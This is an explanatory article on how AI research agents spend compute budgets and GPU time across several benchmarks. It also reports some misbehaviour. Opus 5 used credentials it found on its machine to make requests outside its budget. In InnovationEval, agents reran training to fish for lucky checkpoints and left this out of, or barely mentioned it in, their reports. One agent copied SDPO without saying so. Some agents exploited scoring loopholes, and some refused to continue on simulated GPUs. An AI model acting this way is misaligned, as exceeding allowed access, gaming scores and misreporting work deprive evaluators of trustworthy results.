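Improving the scaffold worked better than changing the training data, and it needs no training. When Opus 5 could change only the training data, its system solved 6 more of 300 SWE-bench attempts and 5 fewer of 267 Terminal-Bench attempts. When it could change only the scaffold, the scores rose by 17 and 12 points. The scaffold runs started from a different model, so the comparison isn't exact. Training did help in some cases. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that an earlier version of its model wrote malformed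 commands, and then raised the model's score on a SWE-bench development test from 34% to 60% without changing the scaffold.

Meng and colleagues also say spending doesn't explain how the six agents rank. Their index averages the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that an agent closed on each of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Spent, out of $2,500 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 0.48 |
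| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 0.21 |

Across all six agents, those that spent more usually scored higher on the index (rank correlation +0.89). Meng and colleagues base their statement on the top four, where DeepSeek beat Astra with less money and Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5.

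Even so, a larger budget wouldn't necessarily raise the scores of the lowest-scoring agents. GPT-6 Sol had the same $2,500 as the others and left 94% of it unspent. On two benchmarks it submitted a system without completing any development evaluations. More careful testing might well have raised its score, and it had enough money left to pay for that.

A budget experiment also depends on the agent staying within its budget. In one RSIGym run, Opus 5 found the credentials for its own language model on its computer and tried them on about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each request, and the balance didn't change. Meng and colleagues stopped the run after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, and excluded it from the results. Huang and colleagues kept such credentials on a separate machine, so agents in RSI Arena could reach models only through a system that charged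 them.

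## How much of their GPU time do agents waste?

An agent can use its whole GPU allowance and still waste much of it. In ComputeWise, Pakhomov and colleagues measured this for eight models from leading AI companies on nine research tasks. Work that the answer needed took 52% of the GPU time, and unneeded work took 22%. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%. ComputeWise kept only tasks on which agents waste time, so these shares aren't an estimate for AI research in general.

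### How can anyone tell which work was needed?

Utilisation can't show this, so an evaluator has to know the right answer and which experiments lead to it. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore built their tasks from runs that other researchers had already recorded, and a simulated GPU replays them:

1. The agent works on a computer with no real GPU, but its monitoring tools report four H100s (eight in one task).
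2. When the agent starts a job, a modified version of PyTorch, the library that most training code uses, looks for a recorded run with the same script and settings.
3. The job then lasts as long as the recorded run did and returns the same results.
4. If the agent has changed the script and no record matches, the job runs on the ordinary processor or the simulator refuses it.

The agent chooses which recorded jobs to run, in what order, and when to stop them. The right answer is known in advance, so agents that find it differ only in how long they take. The method also made it affordable to test agents hundreds of times, but ComputeWise can't include experiments that an agent invents.

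The score is the agent's time to a correct answer divided by the time a careful schedule takes. The agent's time includes thinking and waiting, because nobody else can use the GPUs in the meantime. An answer counts only if the agent has run the experiments that support it. Of 150 runs without help, 125 have a time ratio. In 13 of the others the agent failed to deliver, and in three it refused to go on after concluding that the GPUs were simulated. The median ratio was 1.44. In 32 runs the agent took at least twice as long as the careful schedule, and in nine it took more than four times as long.

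Some of this apparent waste comes from the simulator, which runs each job at half speed when two share a GPU. Small evaluations sharing a real H200 kept 82–89% of their speed. Correcting for this would lower Claude Opus 5.5's median on one task from 1.41 to 1.23.

### Nineteen hours for a four-hour job

Opus spent 19 hours instead of four on the task with nine optimisers, mostly because it ran unneeded training. It had to find an optimiser that, compared with the baseline, lengthens training by no more than 25% and lowers the loss at step 1,000 by at least 0.005. Opus could choose from fifty training runs in the files, five for the baseline and five for each candidate, and each run takes between 68 and 142 minutes.

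A line in the log rules out eight candidates early in their first runs, so only the baseline and the ninth candidate need all five of their runs. Opus held four GPUs for 19.0 hours, or 76 GPU-hours, which divide up as follows:

| Use of the GPUs | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Work that the rule needs | 15.4 | 20% |
| Other training | 55.2 | 73% |
| Idle | 5.4 | 7% |

Although the GPUs were busy 93% of the time, needed work accounts for only about $106 of the run's $520 in GPU time.

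The task files partly justify Opus's extra GPU time, since they ask for five runs of every optimiser. But all five runs of each candidate would take a total of 6.5 hours if each run stopped at the deciding log line. The four-hour schedule is also an unfair comparison because it depends on knowing from the start which candidate will pass. Without that knowledge, Opus's time ratio would fall by about 9%, from 4.8 to 4.4.

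Nine of the twelve runs on this task trained all fifty models to the end. GPT-6 Astra's fastest run kept its GPUs busy 98% of the time and still took 18.1 hours.

### Long jobs that start late

Unneeded training is the main problem in only some tasks. The shares below combine all the models' unassisted runs. Several tasks concern the key-value cache, the memory a language model keeps of text it has already processed.

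| Task | Needed | Unneeded | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a table of 40 cache evaluations (two versions) | 71% | 1–2% | 28% |
| Fill in a table of 38 evaluations on eight GPUs | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Choose a filter for training data | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Choose one of five optimisers (two versions) | 66–67% | 20% | 13–15% |
| Find the cache methods that keep accuracy | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Decide which of three optimisers is best, if any | 42% | 40% | 17% |
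| Choose one of nine optimisers | 22% | 69% | 9% |

In the results tables, agents waste GPU time by running necessary evaluations in a poor order. One of the forty cache evaluations takes 8.1 hours, and the task description lists it 36th. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically started it after four hours, so they couldn't finish before hour 12.1. While it ran on one GPU, the other three finished their work and sat idle. The best schedule starts the long evaluation first and ends after 9.06 hours.

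This comparison is a little harsh on the agents, since no file gives the length of the evaluations. If the schedule were based on lengths guessed from the size of each workload, three of the six Claude medians on the cache tables would fall below 1.25, the level at which Pakhomov and colleagues start to call a run wasteful.

The same agent can also waste very different amounts of GPU time from one run to the next. In the data-filtering task, Opus did the same 16 training jobs in each of three runs and answered correctly every time. The fastest run held the four GPUs for 1.74 hours and the slowest for 3.68 hours. In the slowest run, Opus gave each data filter only one processor task, and all four GPUs sat idle for two hours between batches of training.

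### How the tasks were chosen

Pakhomov and colleagues started with 28 realistic research requests, each built around a guess about how agents lose time. Most of the guesses were wrong, and they dropped twelve requests because agents wasted too little time on them. They kept a request only if at least two of three models took at least 1.25 times as long as its comparison schedule. At least one model also had to keep wasting time when reminded to keep the GPUs busy, and at least one had to when given a job scheduler.

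The 22% and 26% therefore apply to tasks where waste is common and persistent. The nine also overlap, because four reuse many of the same evaluations and the other five use a single collection of training runs.

People waste GPU time too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's GPU cluster by Jeon and colleagues, in which successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their training loss was already within 0.1% of its lowest value. This measure differs from the one used for agents, and the last 0.1% is sometimes worth having. Nobody has given people the ComputeWise tasks, so it isn't clear whether agents waste more GPU time than the researchers they might replace.

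### Reminders, schedulers and background jobs

Pakhomov and colleagues asked the agent to hurry in 14 runs with Haiku and Sonnet. Eight of those runs produced a time ratio, and their median was 1.43, almost the same as the overall median without help.

They also tried a sentence asking the agent to keep every GPU busy "until all the runs are finished", and a scheduler that starts waiting jobs as soon as a GPU is free. Each remedy reduced the idle time it was meant to reduce, but unneeded work grew:

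| Use of GPU time by Haiku and Sonnet | No help | Asked to keep GPUs busy | Job scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, although a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Idle, with no job to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Needed work (the remainder) | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

The needed share rose by less than one percentage point in both cases, partly because the request was worded as an instruction to finish all the runs. In the task with nine optimisers, three of the six runs without help launched fewer than fifty jobs, while all twelve runs with either remedy launched 49 or 50. On the cache tables, the 8.1-hour evaluation typically started at 4.0 hours without help, 5.6 hours with the request and 5.4 hours with the scheduler.

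These failures partly reflect how the tasks were selected, because the benchmark excluded any task that either remedy fixed for every model. The same remedies worked well in an earlier version that used plain lists of jobs. With fourteen jobs of different lengths, Sonnet without help took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. That fell to 1.02 times with the request and 1.08 times with the scheduler. So the request can fix poor packing, but it doesn't help an agent work out which jobs to skip.

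Repeated reminders about low utilisation may even lower an agent's scores. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 14 MLE-bench competitions, with one A100 and 12 hours for each. In one version, the agent received a message whenever GPU or processor utilisation fell below 50%, at most once every five minutes. Its average percentile rank fell from 58.8% to 51.1% (a 7.8-point drop, 95% interval 1.7 to 13.9). The medal rate fell by 10 points, but the interval for that drop just includes zero.

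The trigger may explain some of the loss. A training job can keep the GPU fully busy while the processor has little to do, so the agent could have received up to 144 complaints in 12 hours about efficient work. The interruptions themselves may also distract the agent. In a separate 24-hour test, four short messages about the elapsed time lowered the percentile rank by about five points.

Information the agent can look up seems to work better. When Brilliantov and colleagues removed the agent's tools for running jobs in the background, the score didn't change significantly. When they also removed a tool that shows the hardware's load and the time left, the medal rate was 50.6%, compared with 59.4% for the standard version.

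Garikaparthi and colleagues had no success with background jobs either. They gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for launching several experiments at once and checking on them later. In a reinforcement learning task, the agent started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes, scoring zero. Across the five ResearchGym tasks, the agent averaged 13% of the original papers' scores with the tool and 39% without it. The size of the loss is uncertain because there appears to have been only one run per task with the tool, and on one task that run beat the average without it. GPT-5 is also much weaker than the agents in ComputeWise.

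### Planning before anything runs

Pakhomov and colleagues had more success with a scaffold that makes the agent explain what each job is for:

1. Before launching anything, the agent writes a plan. It quotes the rule for the decision and lists every job that the rule could need, with a guess at how long each will take.
2. For each candidate, the plan marks the cheapest result that could rule it out as a check. The candidate's other jobs wait until it has passed.
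3. A program starts the jobs, giving priority to very long ones and to checks that hold up a lot of other work.
4. When a check finishes, the program sends the result to an agent, which accepts or rejects the candidate. After a rejection, the program cancels the candidate's remaining jobs.

In one task, the agent has to find which cache compression methods stay within 2 points of the uncompressed model on every workload. Half an hour into a run by Sonnet, one method had scored 59.96, more than 2 points below the uncompressed model's 62.42. Sonnet rejected the method seven seconds later, and the program dropped the 8.1-hour evaluation from the queue. Sonnet answered after 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours in a run without help.

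Pakhomov and colleagues took the median time ratio for each combination of model and task and added up the amounts above 1. Across five models, this total fell 82%, from 31.3 to 5.6. It fell about 90% for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A run cost less than $15 in tokens for four of the models, but between about $18 and $183 for Astra, so on a short task the planning could cost more than the GPU time it saves.

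The scaffold can't make up for a bad plan. When the task was to decide which of three optimisers was best, a schedule that checked the statistics along the way could stop after 24 of 49 runs, but only 27 of 48 plans included such a check, and none of Haiku's did. In the task with eight GPUs, every plan underestimated how long the longest evaluation would take, by a factor of 1.4 to 12, so the program usually started it too late.

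Pakhomov and colleagues tuned the scaffold on the same nine tasks, so it may perform worse on other tasks. The scaffold also relies on the agent being able to list its jobs in advance, which is often impossible in research where the next experiment depends on the last result.

### Repeated bugs and training that goes nowhere

Agents can also waste compute by repeating errors. This happens in AIDE, the scaffold GPT-4o was using on MLE-bench in 2024 when it apparently ignored its second GPU. AIDE explores many branches of solutions but doesn't share information about errors between them. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE with GPT-5-mini on nine problems with tabular data. In 46% of the search steps, the agent hit a bug it had already hit in the same run. One such bug came from using a setting that the installed version of LightGBM,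 a program for fitting decision trees, no longer accepted.

Au and colleagues gave the model a shared list of known bugs and fixes before it wrote new code, and added a rule to abandon branches that time out. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8% of steps. Of 90 runs, 38 scored in the top 10% of the human leaderboard, up from 22, and all 90 produced a valid submission, up from 73. Every run had the same two hours on 22 processor cores, so the gain came entirely from better use of the machine. These runs had no GPU, and a script that crashes at once wastes little time, so the 46% doesn't measure the share of GPU-hours wasted.

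Agents can also carry on long after they have stopped making progress. The best GPT-5 run on each ResearchGym task had levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave each of these runs another 12 hours and $10 of tokens, but the results didn't improve, and much of the extra time went into retries. In a run on another version of the setup, the agent checked a stalled training job more than 55 times without noticing that the log never changed.

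### Busy GPUs in large training projects

Long training jobs make it easier to keep GPUs busy. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model, into a general assistant. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind Singularity-Bench.) On average, their model matched the official instruction-tuned version.

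Jobs occupied the GPUs for 3,086 of 3,315 available GPU-hours, or 93%. GPUs were idle because of a delay by the agent less than 1% of the time, even though the agents were active for only about 9% of the campaign. The Athanor software runs jobs in the background and resumes the agent when a result arrives, much as AIRA2 assigns the next job to any free worker. There was no comparison run without Athanor, so its contribution is unknown.

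Measured GPU utilisation was only about 75%. Jobs sometimes held GPUs without using them, which wasted roughly 600 GPU-hours in this campaign. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model writes a batch of answers before each update, and the update can't start until the longest answer is finished. GPUs ran below 10% utilisation for 155 GPU-hours because of this wait. Starting jobs and evaluations took about 90 more GPU-hours.

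Neither percentage measures how much of the work was necessary, because nobody knows the least work needed to build a good assistant. The agents had spent about $10,300 of the campaign's $11,800 when they first tested the model they eventually submitted. The remaining eighth or so of the spending didn't change that model, though some of it may have helped confirm that it was the best choice.

In Singularity-Bench, GPU use depends heavily on the task. Zhou and colleagues traced GPU activity in one run by GPT-6.1 Sol on each of the six tasks. Pre-training and mid-training kept all four GPUs busy most consistently, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. The agent hardly used its GPU when building an agent harness, which mostly involves writing ordinary code. That task's six GPU-hours are therefore an upper limit, and the agent used far less.

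Busy GPUs can also run at very different speeds. In the pre-training task, every agent had four GB300s for 12 hours. Five agents adapted the software that compiles a model's operations into efficient GPU programs, and their training ran at 795–923 teraFLOPS per GPU. The other five agents with valid results ran the operations one by one and reached 307–513 teraFLOPS. The five best models were the five trained with the most computation, between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, while the others used at most 0.67 × 10²⁰. At peak BF16 speed, the four GPUs could have done about 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations in the 12 hours.

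Zhou and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation delivered distinguishes the agents' runs. It doesn't fully explain the results, because the human-built baseline used about twice as much computation as Opus 5.5 but predicted text less well.

Some agents stopped early. In four runs of the model-serving task at reduced reasoning effort, Opus stopped after 3.8 to 10.9 of its 12 hours, despite instructions to use the full time. The shortest run used about 15 of its 48 GPU-hours. The longer sessions produced better servers, but there was only one run at each effort level, so the extra time may not be the reason.

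### What this means for an evaluation's score

The allowance printed in a benchmark's description overstates the compute that reaches the answer. For a task where the necessary work is known, the amount that does reach it is:

useful GPU-hours = GPU-hours allowed × share used before the agent stops × share of that time busy × share of busy time on needed work

If the evaluators had allowed Opus exactly the 76 GPU-hours it held in the task with nine optimisers, the formula would give 76 × 1 × 0.93 × 0.22, or about 15 useful GPU-hours. An agent that stops early lowers the second factor, and one that waits for a single long job lowers the third. The formula leaves out the GPU time lost to inefficient code.

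No single discount works for every agent, or even for one agent on every task. These are median time ratios without help, each from two or three runs:

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cache methods that keep accuracy | 2.48 | 0.98 |
| Choose a filter for training data | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| Choose one of five optimisers (second version) | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| Choose one of nine optimisers | 4.78 | 4.81 |

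With a tight time limit, wasted GPU time can determine whether an agent succeeds. If the data-filtering task had had a two-hour limit, Opus's fastest run would have finished with about 16 minutes to spare and its slowest would have failed. With a four-hour limit, both would have passed, and the score would not have shown the difference between them.

Extra GPUs can hide poor planning in a similar way. An agent that works through the forty cache evaluations in order might reach the 8.1-hour one after four hours on four GPUs and finish at about hour 12. With eight GPUs, it would reach that evaluation after about two hours and finish at about hour 10. A careful agent would start the long evaluation first, so the extra GPUs would save it only about one hour.

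## When does the hardware limit a score, and when does the agent?

Extra GPUs or better planning on the same GPUs can raise an agent's score, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell which was missing. A score is hardware-limited if the same agent would do better with more or better hardware. It is skill-limited if more hardware wouldn't change it but a better agent would raise it.

Three experiments help to tell the two apart:

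| Experiment | If the result is better | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same agent more hardware | The smaller allowance was holding the agent back | The agent may lack skill, ignore the extra hardware, or already be near the best possible score |
| Give a better agent the same hardware | The old score was not the most the machine allowed | The machine may limit both agents, or both may lack the same skill |
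| Run an expert's solution within the same allowance | Hardware alone doesn't explain the agent's score | The expert's solution may not suit that machine |

Either more hardware or a better agent can raise a score. AIRA2 gained 15 points on MLE-bench when it used eight GPUs instead of one, and almost 10 more when it ran a newer language model on the same eight GPUs.

Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, found something similar without any GPU. They planted two or three bugs in the weights of 42 trained neural networks. Agents had 25 minutes on an ordinary processor to restore the lost performance, and could run each network only 50 times. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% on average, while most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 25% in the standard time and 83% with two hours, so the extra time raised its score about as much as replacing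 it with Astra would have. The agents usually found the bugs but often undid correct edits that hadn't yet improved the score, so Gemini may have needed the extra time to recover from its own mistakes rather than for computing.

### Better agents on the same machine

The clearest evidence that skill matters comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, where every model had eight H200s. Prime Intellect reports how much of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record each model closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% over a run of 8.7 days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8% over 1.1 days. After 24 hours, when both had used 192 GPU-hours, Fable had closed 41% and GPT-5.5 had already reached its final 8%. GPT-5.5's score was therefore far below what was possible on that hardware in a day.

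METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that assigned the AI model at random. People had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes it less likely that one group had better engineers. But the eight-hour limit counted only people's active time, so the two groups' agents may have used different amounts of GPU time.

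A better agent's lead can also depend on the budget. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, gave agents a limited number of scores from a hidden judge and asked them to work out what the judge preferred. Fable 5 beat every other model when scores were scarce, but with the largest budget it stopped improving and finished at about the level of Opus 4.6. The experiment limited scores rather than GPUs, but the same could happen with hardware. Evaluators who compare two agents on one small machine can't assume the gap will be the same on a large one.

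### What an expert's solution can prove

If an expert's solution scores higher than an agent's on the same machine, the hardware allows a higher score. But the agent may not have had enough time to find that solution, because the expert ran the failed experiments that led to it elsewhere. RE-Bench largely avoids this problem by having human experts search for a solution on the same hardware as the agents.

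Evaluators can make it easier for an agent to find a solution by telling it what the expert did. Each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gives the agent one record-holding training script from the NanoGPT speedrun and asks it to reproduce the next record. Some versions add hints, up to detailed descriptions of the change. Agents in 2025 still struggled, even with these hints.

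An expert's finished model is weaker evidence than an expert's method run on the agent's hardware, because the finished model may have taken much more computing power to train. *AutoEmbed* (El Assadi, Chung and Shah, 2026) compares agents with a finished model. It gave four agents one H100 for ten hours to train text embedders, models that turn a passage into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Starting from a model with no such training, the agents raised the score from 38.0 to between 58.2 and 62.8. The best came within 1.5 points of a published embedder of the same size, but was still 14 points behind on retrieval, the part of the test that involves finding relevant documents. More GPU time or better training data might close that gap. Running the published embedder's training recipe on one H100 for ten hours would help to separate the two possibilities.

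Sometimes the human solution is too weak to show how much the hardware limits an agent's score. In *AutoRAGBench* (2026), agents have six hours on one H800, a variant of the H100, to build systems that look up documents before answering questions. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 56.1, against 44.4 for a composite of the best human-built systems. It also improved seven human-designed systems by an average of 16.6 points. One H800 was enough for the agent to beat those systems, but their scores can't be used to estimate how much higher an agent could score with two.

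All three experiments need repeated runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. One run on each of two machines therefore can't establish a hardware effect of two or three points.

### Small tables and strong starting models

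Hardware should matter little for small tabular problems. An agent that can fit a set of decision trees in five minutes has time for 288 tries in a day. If the tries are independent and the agent keeps the best one, doubling the machine's speed raises the expected quality of that best try by about 0.2 standard deviations. Au and colleagues raised scores on such problems without changing the machine, mainly by helping the agent avoid known bugs. Hardware should matter more when an agent tries methods that need more computation, as the better-scoring runs on flight delays did.

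A score can depend more on the original model than on the hardware or the agent. El Assadi and colleagues found that the original model's room for improvement had the largest influence on the results. None of the four agents meaningfully improved an embedder that was already strong. When they adapted an embedder to legal, financial, medical or code search, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 8.5 points. A flat score on the strong embedder could be mistaken for a hardware limit or a lack of skill in the agent, when there may be little left to gain.

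Gains on the same H100 also varied widely with the agents' choice of method. Runs that trained all the weights gained 8.9 points on average, and runs that used LoRA gained 2.2. The agents chose their own methods, so they may have picked LoRA in settings where any method would have gained little. In one submission, the embedder was byte-for-byte identical to the original. The text prompts around the model supplied two thirds of that submission's gain, and a bigger machine could hardly have affected that part.

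### Training a language model from scratch

Pre-training is the opposite case, because computing power directly limits how large a model an agent can train and on how much text. PreTrainBench allows sixteen H100s for 24 hours. If the training code reaches 40% of the chips' peak speed for the whole day, the total is:

16 GPUs × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations

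Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" research is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. With *C* operations, *N* parameters and *D* tokens:

*C* = 6*ND* and *D* = 20*N*, so *C* = 120*N*² and *N* = √(*C* ÷ 120)

That gives roughly 2.1 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs about 34 GB and fits easily on each H100, so time would limit the agent long before memory did.

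The Chinchilla research also produced a formula for the loss:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

The constants depend on the text and the way of splitting it into tokens, so the formula is a better guide to differences than to the loss of any particular model. For 24 hours at 40% of peak speed it gives:

| H100s | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 11 billion | 2.77 |
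| 8 | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 2.48 |
| 16 | 2.1 billion | 43 billion | 2.40 |
| 32 | 3.0 billion | 60 billion | 2.33 |

By this estimate, each doubling of the number of GPUs improves the score of any agent that can keep them busy, though by a little less than the previous doubling. Hardware therefore limits a pre-training score at almost any allowance an evaluator could afford.

The result depends on the agent's skill as directly as on the hardware. An agent with sixteen GPUs gets the eight-GPU result if its code runs at 20% of peak speed instead of the assumed 40%, or if it spends 12 of the 24 hours on preliminary experiments. The 40% assumption is optimistic for current agents. The training speeds in Singularity-Bench's pre-training task work out to 12% to 37% of the GB300's peak. At 12%, sixteen H100s do the work of about five at 40%, and the predicted loss rises to 2.54.

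The formula covers only the amount of computation. Agents also choose the data and the model's design, which explains how Opus 5.5 could predict text better than Singularity-Bench's human-built baseline with about half the operations. An evaluator could separate skill at these choices from skill at getting more computation out of the hardware by recording the number of operations in each agent's final run and comparing the run's loss with the loss expected for that number.

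### When a memory limit ends the run

The score can jump when GPU memory reaches a threshold. A job that needs 81 GB fails completely on an 80 GB GPU. One more gigabyte would let it run, but another ten after that might make no difference.

The best measurements of this come from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which covers processors and main memory, not GPUs. Anthropic ran one Claude model under six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. The strictest setting killed the agent's container, its isolated working environment, as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit.

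| Ceiling | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Anthropic noticed the problem when its own scores didn't match the official leaderboard, whose hosting service let containers go over the limit briefly.

Raising the hardware allowance to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising it further helped the agent solve problems: errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if all the runs that no longer hit errors had succeeded, they would explain less than half of that rise. The rest came from approaches that the agent could now complete, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

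In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some agents start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory, and they pass under the same limit. The first group would have passed with more memory or with an approach that used less, so such a failure depends on both the hardware and the agent.

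GPU memory can produce the same pattern, since a model too big for full training on an A10 may still fit if the agent chooses QLoRA.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic gave the agent up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. If the attempts were independent and about three quarters of them passed, the gain's standard error would be about 1.3 points, so it could be noise. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because every setting used the same problems.

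Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set two memory levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container is killed. It recommends choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than the noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount met that condition and cut infrastructure errors by about two thirds.

The benchmark's maintainers have since made changes of this kind. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1, and the pass rate rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of mismatched resources, outdated software or faulty instructions. Several tasks that no agent had solved proved solvable. Marten writes in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that the person who wrote Anthropic's study devised the method for setting resources in the latest version.

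### InnovationEval: plenty of GPU time and little progress

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a case where hardware was almost certainly not the main problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage that turns a pre-trained language model into a useful one. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

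Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced after the two models' training data ended. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, the model learns only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback included and in effect acts as its own teacher, so it gets information about the individual steps of its answer.

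Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when scores are compared after similar amounts of elapsed time. A more generous comparison gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol's gain also seems to have come from older methods it had access to. Fable's method produced no real improvement.

One of the standard SDPO training runs on reasoning problems takes about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, so the allowance of 3,000 GPU-hours would cover about 125 runs. That is far more than the agents needed to test a good idea. Inventing SDPO may have taken more than 3,000 GPU-hours, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents had as much computing power as their human rivals.

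How the agents used their time also suggests a lack of skill. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look good. Fable described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't report its own at all. An agent with a promising idea but too few GPUs would have had better uses for those hours. A larger GPU allowance would also have made this fishing more effective, so it could have raised the reported score without producing a better method.

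Epoch then came close to running the expert's solution by giving Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, but the model still didn't match the published result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra reimplemented part of SDPO without saying so and got the highest score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. The agents therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they knew it, in addition to the difficulty of thinking of it.

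InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, and Epoch didn't rerun the agents with a larger allowance. The results can't rule out that Sol would have found something with 30,000 GPU-hours, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of GPUs explains most of the gap.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu et al.), an older benchmark, tested agents based on models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5 on AI research tasks. The agents took over 11 hours to reach their best results, so a shorter limit would have lowered their scores. But they were also impatient and managed their resources poorly, so a better agent might have needed less time.

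### Do small machines predict research at a leading laboratory?

People often use these scores to judge how well agents could do research inside a leading AI company, which has many thousands of GPUs. Working with one A100 or H100 is very different, and researchers disagree about how much the difference matters.

The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* uses a single A100 and a small image classifier for its tests, partly because repeatedly training a next-generation language model would cost far too much. The small task also has a precise goal, and people have put some effort into it without using up all the easy gains, so an agent's progress can still be meaningful.

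Some discoveries on small models have also worked on larger ones. People competing to train small networks as fast as possible developed the Muon optimiser, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later used it for models thousands of times larger. This is encouraging, but it's only one success, and people rarely hear about the many small-scale tricks that later failed.

The main argument against relying on small tests is that the best method can change with the compute budget. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common reinforcement learning methods in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO does not. With little computing power, the critic saved enough attempts to justify training it. With a lot, GRPO could match PPO using less training compute. An agent on a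 small machine could therefore correctly recommend PPO there, but the recommendation would be wrong for a large laboratory. The point at which GRPO caught up also depended on the difficulty of the task, so there is no simple correction for scale.

Large projects also include work that doesn't arise on one GPU, such as dividing a model among thousands of chips and recovering when some fail. A score from a single H100 doesn't measure how well an agent does that work.

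Agents can score well on small tests without new ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions from agents working on AI research tasks. Only three used an approach that clearly went beyond established ones, while 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. Most combined known techniques. That is useful in a large laboratory too, but its own engineers will already have tried many of the same combinations.

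Larger evaluations are coming. OpenRSI, a project with university partners, has published a sample pre-training task that needs 18,432 H100-hours per run, 48 times as many as PreTrainBench allows. At $2.50 per H100-hour, a run would cost about $46,000. The task's models have up to 2.5 billion parameters, which is still small by a leading company's standards.

Evidence from real projects suggests that at least the agents' engineering skills carry over. The Chinese news report *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) describes a code model that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil trained from scratch with AI agents in three and a half months. The agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging. The computing cost just under $10 million, enough for up to four million H100-hours at $2.50 each. On code from seven outside projects, the model ranked second to Kimi K3 among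 the models Mirendil compared.

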